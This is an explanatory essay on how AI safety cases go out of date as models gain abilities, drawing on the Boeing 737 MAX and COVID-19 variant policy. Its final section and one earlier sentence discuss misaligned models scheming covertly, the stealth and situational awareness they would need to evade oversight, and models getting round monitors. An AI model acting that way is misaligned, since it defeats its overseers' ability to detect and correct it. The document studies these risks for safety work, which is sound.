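# How AI safety cases go out of date when models become more capable

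## What a safety case is and how it stops being true

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. More recently, companies, governments and researchers have begun writing them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Many of these AI safety cases depend on the system being unable to do something dangerous. Because AI systems gain abilities quickly, an argument that was sound when its writers signed it can stop being true within months.

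*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to the energy, petrochemical and transport industries, where they grew out of a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Safety in those industries had meant following design rules, and critics objected that the rules did not push companies to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole. With a safety case, a system counts as unsafe until its developer presents a convincing argument that it is safe. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, which ties the case to "a given application in a given environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) finds that safety cases are now prominent in the policies of leading AI developers and in international research agendas.

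The main purpose of a safety case, according to Buhl and colleagues, is to inform large decisions such as whether to release a system. The developer writes the case, an internal team or an outside auditor reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. The case stays useful after the release because it sets out which evidence supports which conclusion. If a safeguard stops working, staff can trace which conclusions depended on it, provided that somebody goes back to the document. Buhl and colleagues also report a standing objection from other industries that an adequate case is so hard to write and review that producing one can give false assurance. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

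### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a company wants to release a chat assistant and worries that it might help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company writes a test of 100 questions about practical laboratory problems. The experts it consults judge that a model scoring below 60 could not give an amateur significant help, and the assistant scores 40. (The numbers are invented.) The safety case then has four parts:

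- Claim: releasing the assistant does not significantly raise an amateur's chance of making a biological weapon.
- Argument: an amateur would need help with practical laboratory problems, and a model that scores below 60 cannot supply it.
- Evidence: the score of 40, the questions, the experts' reasons for choosing 60, and a record of how the testers ran the test.
- Context: this version of the assistant, without web search, on the company's own chat page.

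Buhl and colleagues call the claim the objective and the context the scope. In their sketch of a safety case, the objective is that the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. They insist that the argument be a separate part. Test results alone are not a safety case, which must also include the reasons the results should make people think the system is safe.

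In a full case the top claim splits into narrower claims, for example one for each dangerous ability, and these split again until each rests directly on evidence. Claims Arguments Evidence and Goal Structuring Notation are two standard notations for laying out this structure, which also helps critics identify the step they doubt. A specific doubt that would break a step of the argument if it were true is called a defeater. One obvious defeater here is that testers may have put too little effort into elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do, and so recorded 40 when more thorough testers would have recorded 65.

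### Frameworks, thresholds and two kinds of argument

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such a policy at the end of 2025. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the earliest to September 2023. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers a single system. The safety case may rely on the framework, but Buhl and colleagues point out that proving that the company followed its own policy is not enough. The case must also argue that following the policy keeps the risk acceptable.

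A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Most companies describe their thresholds in words like these, so someone has to decide which test results count as crossing one. An alert threshold is a lower level that triggers closer study before the model reaches the capability threshold.

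An inability argument holds that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm. A safeguard argument accepts that the system may have the ability and holds that protections around it, such as filters, monitoring and limits on access, prevent the harm. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to be released if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. Safeguard arguments also depend on other claims. In a template from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), the claim that a capable system is restricted is joined by claims that nobody will modify it to unlock the dangerous abilities and that nobody will steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Growth in ability directly weakens an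 inability argument, but it weakens a safeguard argument only sometimes, for instance when the model learns to get round its monitors. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reviews a case built mostly on safeguards and observes that many doubts that would be fatal to an inability argument alone do less damage to such a case.

Developers nevertheless tend to begin by arguing that a model is unable to cause the harm, since that is simpler to argue while it remains true. AISI wrote in 2024 that capability tests were enough for certain severe risks because existing models could not pose them. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic expects a case against sabotage by AI systems to "rely heavily on capability limitations" at first, and to need other support as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

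### Margin, validity condition and expiry

The margin is the distance between what a system can do now and the level at which the safety argument fails. In the invented example it is 20 points. A validity condition is a stated fact about the system, its use or the world that must stay true for the safety case to hold, such as "with the tools its users have, the assistant scores below 60". Expiry is the moment a validity condition becomes false.

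Now suppose the company adds web search to the assistant, and with web search it would score 62. The case has expired, even though all the evidence in the file is still accurate, including the score of 40 on the day of the test. That score no longer supports the claim, but rereading the file won't reveal this. Expiry is silent when nobody monitors anything that would show it. To detect it, safety engineers use safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities with limits, each tied to one claim in the case. If an indicator crosses its limit, the claim may be false. Here, the score from a monthly rerun of the test with all current tools would work as an indicator.

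Buhl and colleagues build expiry into their sketch of a safety case. It allows for the improvement they expect from one year of better prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps), and for further training that uses over 10 per cent of the computing power of the original training run. Once the system exceeds these buffers, the developer must prepare a new safety case. The training buffer is easier to track, because a company knows how much computing power it has used. The other buffer depends on a forecast, and if outside programmers find better scaffolding sooner than expected, it may run out in less than a year.

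When a safety case expires, the company loses its justification for treating the system as safe. The system may still not be dangerous, because the 60-point line may have been cautious and amateurs may fail for other reasons. But under the rule that a system counts as unsafe until someone argues otherwise, losing the justification should be enough to reopen the decision.

Safety cases also fail in other ways, which need different remedies. Some are wrong from the start. This would be true here if proper elicitation would have produced a score of 65 before the release, and a better first review might have caught the error. Others stop being valid because of a change that everyone recognises. The company trains a successor model, knows that the old test no longer covers it, and either writes a new case or goes without one.

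A failure is harder to prevent when nobody connects the change that caused it to the safety case. For example, the product team that adds web search to a model may never have read the safety case, and the safety team may hear about web search but think of it as a convenience for users. More care when signing the case would not have helped, and neither would a rule about new models, because web search was treated as a product feature.

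### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a thoroughly investigated example from aviation. It was a new version of an old airliner, with larger engines that tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the report of an 18-month investigation by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, MCAS at first worked only at higher speeds, in conditions that airline flights rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those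 speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original.

Boeing's hazard analysis classified an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", a grade below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigators. The grade determined how much protection the design needed. It depended on the assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and would act at once to correct it. In a safety case, these assumptions would be called validity conditions.

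The NTSB records that Boeing had pilots re-evaluate the hazard in a motion simulator after the March 2016 change, and that the grade stayed the same. But the tests moved the stabiliser without reproducing the fault that might cause the movement, such as a false reading from the sensor that measures the angle of the wings to the air. The tests also left out the other cockpit alarms that a false reading would set off. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites an international review team's finding that Boeing's certification plans and preliminary safety assessment still did not describe the expansion of MCAS at low speed.

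Some staff at the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), knew of the change, but not everyone who needed to know did. AIN (2020), an aviation news outlet, reported a government inspector general's conclusion that FAA flight-test staff knew, while key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. Boeing replied to the House committee that it had told the FAA on numerous occasions, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded function in flight tests. Both accounts can be true. At about eight in the morning on 30 March 2016, two of the programme's leaders approved the redesign. A little over three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The official, who did not know of the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the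 pilot knew of it.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on the two planes died. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots faced several alarms at once and did not respond as the hazard analysis had assumed.

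The analysis was partly wrong from the start, and the later change made the error more dangerous. The assumption about pilots was already doubtful before the redesign, because in November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". In 2013 Boeing employees also agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". The case is instructive for AI because the failure required so little rule-breaking. The DOT Office of Inspector General, the watchdog of the US Department of Transportation, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that a significant misunderstanding of MCAS had still resulted. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737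 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes MCAS as having grown from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive". The experts found that the process for changed aircraft dealt well with separate changes but poorly with their cumulative effect.

### Why AI is prone to silent expiry

Boeing changed a known limit at a meeting on a specific date, and it did not want a more powerful MCAS for its own sake. An AI developer's safety case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, but the developer is working to improve those same abilities. A model that reads papers more closely and finds the fault in a failed experiment is a better product for biologists, but it also scores closer to 60 on the invented test. An improvement that staff hear about as good news will often also reduce the company's safety margin.

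AI research is the clearest example. One of Anthropic's current thresholds is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research. A safety case that relies on models staying below this threshold holds only while the industry falls short of one of its own goals. Anthropic adds that automated AI research could make the other dangers on its list develop very quickly. A safety margin expected to last a year at the ordinary rate of progress would then run out sooner, in biology and sabotage as well as in research.

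A specific capability can also increase without anyone deciding that it should. Training that aims at general competence can raise many abilities together, including some that no one thought to list, and users keep finding better prompts and tools after release. Developers do retest their models, and nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared set out when or how often evaluations must take place. A new model is an obvious reason to retest, but the company may not recognise a new search tool or an outsider's scaffolding as a change to the system.

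## How pandemic rules set for one variant failed against a faster one

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments decided which restrictions to keep partly by estimating how fast the virus was spreading. In 2021 the Delta variant, first detected in India, displaced the Alpha variant in one country after another. Delta spread much faster, so the same restrictions that had been enough against Alpha were no longer enough. An AI safety case can expire in a similar way when the system it covers becomes more capable. The pandemic example is easier to study because epidemiologists can write the restrictions' safety margin as a formula and laboratories counted the variants every week.

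### How much faster a virus can become before the rules fail

The effective reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects under current immunity and restrictions. Cases grow when R is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. In its simplest form, R is a product of three quantities:

R = R0 × c × s

R0, the basic reproduction number, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and everyone lives normally. The fraction of normal contacts that still take place is c, and the fraction of the population still susceptible is s. A modelling study, *The impact of COVID-19 vaccination in the US*, uses the same product, R0 × c × s, but combines R0 and c into one number that changes over time.

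Suppose R0 is 4, restrictions halve people's contacts, and 45 per cent of the population is still susceptible. R is then 4 × 0.5 × 0.45, or 0.9, and the epidemic shrinks. A variant that is 50 per cent more transmissible raises R0 to 6. With the same restrictions and immunity, R is 1.35 and the epidemic grows. The numbers in this example and the next are invented.

The margin in this example is small. The restrictions fail against any variant that is more than 11 per cent more transmissible, because 1 divided by 0.9 is 1.11. To withstand a variant 76 per cent more transmissible, which is one estimate of Delta's advantage over Alpha, the rules would have had to hold R for Alpha below 0.57. In the example, that means cutting contacts to about 32 per cent of normal instead of 50 per cent. People would have to accept this heavier burden while cases were already falling, and they would see no immediate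 benefit from it.

In the formula, a variant can use up the margin by raising either R0 or s. Delta raised R0 by spreading more easily, and it raised s by infecting some people whom vaccines or past infections had protected against the older variant.

### Why the total keeps falling

Suppose 1,000 people are infected, 990 with the older variant and 10 with the new one. The older variant has an R of 0.9, so its infections fall by 10 per cent with each generation, which takes about five days. The new variant has an R of 1.35, so its infections grow by 35 per cent over the same period.

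| Day | Older variant | New variant | Total | New variant's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 15 | 722 | 25 | 746 | 3% |
| 30 | 526 | 61 | 587 | 10% |
| 45 | 384 | 149 | 532 | 28% |
| 60 | 280 | 366 | 646 | 57% |
| 75 | 204 | 902 | 1,105 | 82% |

(Because of rounding, some rows do not add up exactly.)

The total falls for nine generations, to about 530 on day 45, and then climbs past its starting point before day 75. But the rules had already failed on day 0, because they could not contain the new variant. An official who estimated R from all cases together on that day would have got 0.90, because the new variant made up only 1 per cent of cases. This combined estimate passes 1 only when the new variant makes up more than 22 per cent of cases.

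Waiting for the total to rise lets the new variant spread to many more people. Stopping it takes a further cut of about 26 per cent in contacts, whether the government acts on day 0 or day 45. But by day 45, 15 times as many people are infected with the new variant as on day 0, and by day 75, 90 times as many. The total also falls during those first 45 days, which looks like a good reason to relax the rules further.

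To notice the failure on day 0, somebody has to count the variants separately and know roughly how fast each one spreads. Even a correct count of 10 cases in 1,000 is weak evidence at first, because a few infections at one party can make a variant look fast.

### England's roadmap and its fourth test

In February 2021 the British government published a roadmap for lifting England's third lockdown in four steps. Before each step, it assessed four tests:

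- The vaccination programme was still succeeding.
- The evidence showed that vaccines were effective in keeping people out of hospital.
- There was no risk of overwhelming the National Health Service.
- New variants of concern did not change the assessment of the risks.

In a safety case, the fourth test would be a validity condition, because the government had written in advance that its plan depended on which virus was circulating.

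England reopened schools on 8 March and shops and outdoor hospitality on 12 April. Delta appeared in early April, mainly in London and the north-west. Public Health England, the national health agency, listed it as a variant under investigation on 15 April and as a variant of concern on 6 May. Step three went ahead on 17 May, allowing people to meet indoors in pubs and restaurants again. Sonabend, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Non-pharmaceutical interventions, vaccination, and the SARS-CoV-2 delta variant in England*, later estimated that the overall R had risen above 1 by mid-May. They had data up to the end of July, whereas officials in May had only a few weeks of Delta cases. Still, when step three went ahead, England had a written condition about variants and a laboratory network that had found Delta.

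The last step, which would lift all remaining restrictions, was due no earlier than 21 June. Between 23 May and 17 June, daily reported cases rose from 1,734 to 9,371 and daily hospital admissions from 114 to 242, while daily deaths went from 7 to 6. Deaths follow infections by weeks, and vaccination had made infections less likely to be fatal, so anyone who judged the roadmap by deaths alone would have missed the warning signs in cases and admissions.

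These figures come from Panovska-Griffiths, Swallow and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical and agent-based modelling of the transmissibility of different SARS-CoV-2 variants*, who did the analysis in June 2021 to help the government decide on step four. To measure how much faster Delta spread, they first used sequenced samples from 311 local authorities to estimate the difference between the daily growth rates of Delta and Alpha. They then converted this into relative transmissibility with the formula exp(Δr × T), where Δr is the difference in growth rates and T is the time between one infection and the next, which they took as 5.5 days. American data allow a rough check. *Genomic Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 Variants* (Lambrou, Shirk and colleagues, 2022) found that Delta's share of infections at first doubled every 7.2 days. With that rate, the formula gives Delta an advantage of about 70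 per cent over the mixture of variants it was displacing.

Panovska-Griffiths and colleagues estimated that Delta's transmission advantage over Alpha was 65 to 90 per cent, depending on the area, in parts of England where Delta had become common. They then modelled the epidemic with Covasim, which simulates individual people meeting at home, at school, at work and in the community. They used 100,000 simulated people to represent a population of 56 million and adjusted the model to match the cases, admissions and deaths recorded from September 2020 to 20 June 2021. They ran each scenario 100 times. In the simulations, lifting the remaining restrictions on 21 June led to a large third wave. Waiting a month made the wave much smaller but did not prevent it.

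The paper also gives a doubtful Covasim estimate of 80 per cent for Delta's advantage, as support for the range from sequencing. The fitted multipliers are 1.8 for Alpha and 2.6 for Delta, and the 80 per cent seems to come from subtracting 1.8 from 2.6. If both multipliers share a baseline, dividing 2.6 by 1.8 gives the correct figure, 44 per cent. The sequencing range does not depend on this calculation, and Sonabend and colleagues reached a figure similar to that range, 76 per cent, with a different model (95 per cent credible interval 69 to 83). Even 44 per cent would be four times the 11 per cent margin of rules that hold R at 0.9.

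The government moved step four to 19 July. Sonabend and colleagues estimated the delay's effect using a model of both variants fitted to hospital, antibody, testing and sequencing data for each English region. Under their central assumptions, hospital admissions would have peaked at 3,900 a day if restrictions had been lifted on 21 June, compared with 1,400 for 19 July. The four weeks allowed the health service to give another 2.8 million first doses and 3.8 million second doses. The delay cut projected deaths up to June 2022 by about 20 per cent, a much smaller reduction than in peak admissions.

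The size of the effect is very uncertain. The credible intervals for the two peaks, 1,500 to 5,700 and 700 to 1,700, overlap slightly, and nobody can observe the wave that a June opening would have caused. Its direction is more certain, because a delay helped in every scenario the team tried. When the team ran the model without Delta, lifting all restrictions on 21 June caused no substantial wave, so the original date had been reasonable for the virus that the planners knew about.

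### The American mask guidance

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised on 13 May 2021 that fully vaccinated people no longer needed to wear masks or keep their distance. Cases were falling at the time. *Modeling of Future COVID-19 Cases, Hospitalizations, and Deaths, by Vaccination Rates* (Borchering, Viboud and colleagues, 2021), published that week, combined projections from six modelling teams for four scenarios, with high or low vaccination and with precautions such as masks and distancing declining by half or by four-fifths between April and September. All four scenarios projected a sharp fall in cases by July.

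Every scenario included the Alpha variant, which the teams assumed to be 50 per cent more transmissible than earlier strains, but none included Delta. The teams listed this as a limitation and noted that other variants might have different effects. They also warned that dropping precautions too quickly could undo the gains from vaccination, so their work hardly endorsed the new guidance. But a reader who remembered only the sharp fall by July would have forgotten the condition attached to it.

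American surveillance could barely detect Delta at that point. *Genomic Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 Variants Circulating in the United States* (Paul, France and colleagues, 2021) reports that the CDC had sequences for 3.1 per cent of positive tests in the two weeks ending 24 April, the last period with direct measurements. Sequences arrived about three weeks after sample collection. Delta was not among the six variants that the report listed as each accounting for more than 1 per cent of infections.

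Lambrou and colleagues later calculated that Delta reached 1 per cent in the week ending 1 May, passed 50 per cent in the week ending 26 June and passed 95 per cent in the week ending 31 July. Conditions when the guidance came out on 13 May were therefore almost exactly those at the start of the invented example, with a fast variant at about 1 per cent and total cases falling. Cases began to climb around 20 June, some 50 days after Delta reached 1 per cent. This is close to the example's 45 days partly by luck, since the real R of each variant kept changing as people got vaccinated and took off their masks.

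The CDC changed its advice on 27 July, eleven weeks after the original guidance and a month after Delta had come to account for most cases. *Guidance for Implementing COVID-19 Prevention Strategies* (Christie, Brooks and colleagues, 2021), the document that made the change, reports that cases had risen by about 300 per cent in the five weeks to 23 July. It asked vaccinated people to wear masks again in indoor public places wherever transmission was substantial or high, which meant counties with at least 50 new cases per 100,000 people in a week or at least 8 per cent of tests coming back positive. The CDC told local officials to check these numbers at least weekly. The new advice therefore depended on a changing measure of local transmission as well as on vaccination status, the basis of the May advice. Daily cases still rose from 11,000 on 20 June to 166,000 on 1 September, according to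 *Enhanced Vaccine Effectiveness during the Delta Phase of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of people insured through the public Medicare programme.

*Projected resurgence of COVID-19 in the United States in July—December 2021* (Truelove, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough idea of how much faster than Alpha a variant could have spread that summer without causing a new wave. Teams made projections with different values for Delta's transmission advantage over Alpha. At 20 per cent, the epidemic continued to decline everywhere in the country. At 40 per cent, a modest wave peaked in early October, and at 60 per cent, a large one peaked in September. Under the teams' assumptions about vaccination and behaviour, a slightly faster variant would not have caused a new wave, but Delta was much faster than that.

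### South Korea's reopening

South Korea's dates fit this pattern less well, although the country is often cited as another example. By the autumn of 2021, 70 per cent of the population had received two vaccine doses. In late October the government announced its plan, "Living with COVID", to end all restrictions in three stages by February 2022. The reopening began in November, but infections rose and the government suspended it in December. *Navigating the dual dilemma between lives, rights and livelihoods*, a comparison of policy in three Asian countries, attributes the suspension to Omicron, the variant that followed Delta.

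Omicron began spreading in South Korea on 1 December, according to *Political construction of risk perception and preventive behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic*, and *How to cope with emerging viral diseases* reports that it became dominant only in January. Infections had started rising in November, so Omicron did not start the rise. The planners of the November reopening knew they were dealing with Delta. Together with slow vaccination, it had driven the country's fourth wave in July, as *COVID-19 outbreak, herd immunity formation, and future public health strategies* describes, and the government had responded with its strictest level of social distancing in the capital region. By early September, Delta had replaced every other variant.

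Jung, Huh and colleagues had modelled this reopening, with Delta included, in *Model-informed COVID-19 exit strategy* (2022). Their model divided the population into four age groups and used national records of cases, variants and vaccinations up to 8 September 2021. It projected that the country could move to the lightest level of distancing in November without a resurgence, provided vaccination went to plan and no faster variant emerged. It also projected that lifting all restrictions gradually, over more than four months, would keep severe cases within the 800 to 1,000 available intensive-care beds until the end of 2022.

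A rough calculation from Jung and colleagues' estimates shows how much this depended on the vaccines. They put R under the lightest restrictions at 1.49 for the strain that dominated in late 2020 and found Delta 1.6 times as transmissible, so Delta's R would be about 2.4 in a population without immunity. To keep R below 1, no more than 42 per cent of people could remain susceptible. Fewer than 1 per cent of South Koreans had had a confirmed infection, so nearly all the immunity had to come from vaccines. With 70 per cent of people vaccinated, the vaccines had to block about 83 per cent of infections. If that protection faded to 60 per cent, R would rise to about 1.4 even without a new variant. The calculation leaves out age groups and the vaccinations still to come, both of which the full model included. Jung and colleagues considered fading immunity and judged that it would matter little,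 because South Korea had vaccinated late and was planning boosters for those at high risk.

Behaviour probably contributed to the November rise too, and none of this proves that fading immunity caused it. *A novel approach to estimating ℛt through infection networks*, which used phone-company data on people's movements up to December 2021, found that South Koreans moved around more whenever the government relaxed the rules. Omicron then made the situation much worse. *COVID-19 Cases and Deaths among Healthcare Personnel* gives an average of 9 deaths a day in the Delta period and 44 a day in the Omicron period up to early February 2022. In March, the country recorded more than 600,000 new cases in a day. By then the government was easing restrictions again, relying on high vaccination and Omicron's milder course. The November reopening is better evidence that wrong assumptions about immunity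 and behaviour can make a plan fail than that a new variant can.

### Separating the variant from immunity and behaviour

The clearest evidence that the variant itself mattered comes from England, where Alpha and Delta circulated at the same time. Sonabend and colleagues estimated that R for Alpha stayed below 1 until mid-July, while R for Delta stayed above 1. Both variants were spreading among the same people under the same rules, so a general increase in socialising cannot explain the difference. A general loss of immunity could explain it only if it favoured one variant.

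Delta's partial escape from immunity gave it some advantage. The team assumed, from earlier studies, that two doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine prevented 74 per cent of infections with Alpha but only 58 per cent with Delta. For the Pfizer vaccine the figures were 93 and 85 per cent. Escape is a property of the variant, unlike waning, in which protection against every variant fades with time. Both raise s in the formula. A booster campaign may help with either, but of the two, only escape appears suddenly with a new variant.

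The effects of behaviour were harder to interpret, even for experts. When R rose sharply in England in early July, the modelling groups advising the government concluded that it was a late effect of step three. But the rise was concentrated among young men, and Sonabend and colleagues came to think that people gathering to watch the Euro 2020 football tournament had probably caused it. Cases then fell by half within two weeks of mid-July, just as the last restrictions were lifted, partly because of school holidays and a wave of self-isolation. Case counts from the fortnight after the July opening were therefore a poor guide to the effect of lifting restrictions.

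In the United States, Delta's speed was only part of the explanation. The country reported 1,256,000 cases from 4 to 31 July, while the median projection by Truelove and colleagues was 218,000. The reported count was higher than even the projections for the fastest variant. Truelove and colleagues suggested that their models might have been wrong about Delta itself, the vaccines' effect on infection, or how people behaved after most states dropped their mask rules. Their scenarios had not specified any waning of immunity.

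The Medicare study found that the vaccines' protection did wane, but that their measured effectiveness rose during the Delta wave, contrary to expectation. One possible explanation is that people started wearing masks and keeping their distance again before the government told them to. If so, people's behaviour helped Delta spread in June but slowed it in August.

An outbreak in Provincetown, a holiday town in Massachusetts, shows how easily people can misread such data. After the July 4 celebrations, 74 per cent of the reported cases were in fully vaccinated people, many of whom had gone to crowded indoor events without masks, as the guidance then allowed. About 68 per cent of eligible residents in the county were vaccinated, and where most people are vaccinated, many of the infected will be too, so the figure does not prove that the vaccines had failed. The CDC's report, *Outbreak of SARS-CoV-2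 Infections, Including COVID-19 Vaccine Breakthrough Infections*, cautioned that its data were insufficient to draw conclusions about how well the vaccines worked. The cases did show that vaccinated people could take part in a large outbreak, which was the relevant fact for a rule that let them go without masks. *Transmission from vaccinated individuals in a large SARS-CoV-2 Delta variant outbreak* notes that the outbreak contributed to the CDC's decision to recommend masks again.

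### The German evidence that loosening was not the mistake

Koslow, Kühn and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriate relaxation of non-pharmaceutical interventions minimizes the risk of a resurgence*, found that Germany did not need to keep every restriction until Delta had passed. They modelled each German county separately, with six age groups, commuting between counties and the vaccination programme, and assumed that Delta was 40 to 60 per cent more infectious than Alpha. They compared lifting local restrictions at the start of July with lifting them at the start of August. For each date, they modelled one version in which people stopped wearing masks when restrictions were lifted and commuters took no tests, and another in which people kept wearing masks and commuters had taken weekly tests beforehand. They ran each version 500 times, simulating the 90 days from 6 June.

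In the simulation, opening in July without masks led to rising infections within about two weeks. Keeping masks and testing commuters substantially reduced infections, even with the July date. Opening in August without masks kept infections low until mid-August, but if Delta was 60 per cent more infectious, they then rose steeply as children went back to school. The safest choice was to open in August and keep masks. About 35 million people were fully vaccinated by 1 August, compared with 20 to 25 million on 1 July.

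The same relaxation could therefore be safe or unsafe, depending on its date and which protections stayed in place. This agrees with the English result, in which four weeks of vaccination made a large difference to the peak. The mistake was to keep a date or rule after the estimates behind it had stopped being true, but Delta's arrival did not by itself make every reopening plan wrong.

The German result also has limits, because the model left out waning vaccine protection and its 90-day run, starting in June, ended before winter. Some of the conditions it depended on also did not hold. Germany gave 10.1 million first doses in the month to 9 July but only 3.4 million in the month after, and Koslow and colleagues used the slower figures in their revised paper. By early November, some counties were recording around 700 infections per 100,000 people a week. The team then simulated mid-October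 to January and found that even cutting contacts by 42 per cent on average, with masks and distancing still in place, would not break that wave. Good timing in summer had postponed the problem, but Germany did not vaccinate enough people in the meantime.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

In the analogy between a new variant and a more capable AI system, the warning about totals carries over well. Suppose the company from the earlier example counts all reported misuse of its chat assistant each month. The count may fall because its filters are getting better at stopping common scams, even as the assistant becomes able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Like the official who watched total cases, the company would see a real improvement in a number that does not measure the condition its safety case depends on.

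The analogy is weaker when it comes to the source of the change. Health agencies learned about Delta from people who were already infected, whereas an AI developer builds its next model and can test it before anyone else uses it. An AI company that is surprised by what its own new model can do therefore has less of an excuse than the planners of England's roadmap. Changes after a release are more like variants, because an outside programmer may find a better way to use the model without telling the company. Rival models also come from outside the company, which matters for any safety case with a condition about the state of the whole industry.

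Another difference is that transmissibility is a single number, while capability takes many to describe. If restrictions hold R at 0.9, they fail against any variant more than about 11 per cent more transmissible. An AI model may get much better at reading scientific papers and only slightly better at finding the fault in a failed experiment, and developers have no formula that combines the two into a chance that an amateur succeeds. The invented assistant's margin of 20 points means something only if the experts were right to draw the line at 60, which is why setting margins for AI models takes so much judgement. The contrast is not absolute, since Delta also escaped some immunity and researchers' estimates of how much faster it spread ranged from 40 to 90 per cent. But they were estimating the same quantity, and more data could bring their estimates closer together.

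Sequencing was also a more direct measurement than a capability test. A laboratory can tell from a sample's genome whether it is Delta, although the sample may be unrepresentative or three weeks old, and the genome alone does not show how fast the variant spreads. Unlike this identification, a capability test score depends on how much effort the testers put into eliciting the model's abilities, and it is only indirect evidence of whether the model could help someone in a real laboratory. The AI equivalent of the 10 variant cases on day 0 may therefore be missing from the data even when somebody looks for it.

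The failure of the pandemic rules also became visible sooner than the failure of an AI safety case may. Infected people fell ill and got tested, so the failure showed up in the case figures within about two months, whether or not anyone had been counting variants. Many AI safety cases concern events that should almost never happen. For example, the sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets a limit of one in ten million a year. If the real probability became a thousand times higher, it would still be only one in ten thousand a year, and years could pass without an event that revealed the change. A developer that waits for harm to show that its safety case is out of date could wait far longer than 45 days, and the first harm it sees might be the disaster that the case was meant to rule out.

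## Writing down the conditions under which the case holds

The fourth test in England's roadmap was a written validity condition, but its wording named no measurement that would show it to be false. Officials had to judge for themselves whether Delta had changed the risks. An AI developer can leave less to judgement by writing each condition in a form that somebody can check. The procedure has five steps:

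1. List every claim in the safety case that depends on something the model cannot do, along with the facts about users, tools and oversight that those claims take for granted.
2. Record the evidence for each claim and the date when testers collected it.
3. Name an observation that would show the claim to be false.
4. Name a person who watches for that observation and has the authority to reopen the case.
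5. Give the whole case a date on which it ends unless somebody renews it.

The hardest part is naming an observation that would count against each claim. "The assistant is not dangerous in biology" is too vague to check, whereas a single test run can contradict "the assistant scores below 60 with the tools its users have". If the writers cannot think of such an observation, they have probably worded the claim too loosely. The end date covers changes that nobody thought to watch for.

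The list has to cover the setting as well as the model. Britain's Military Aviation Authority says in its guidance for military aircraft, the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, that a written description of the intended use makes it much easier to judge whether the old argument still holds when the system gets a new task.

### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) published a safety case for the company's internal use of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They claimed that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers did not intend, and they focused on scheming, in which a model pursues such aims covertly. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability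 Safety Case* that the case was more explicit about its structure than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model.

The argument involves two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing, and situational awareness is the ability to learn facts about oneself and one's surroundings and put them to use. The reasoning then runs as follows:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
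- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
- Therefore it cannot cause severe harm.

DeepMind justifies requiring such high stealth by comparing the model with employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to succeed. DeepMind cites its own tests of both abilities to show that the model falls short.

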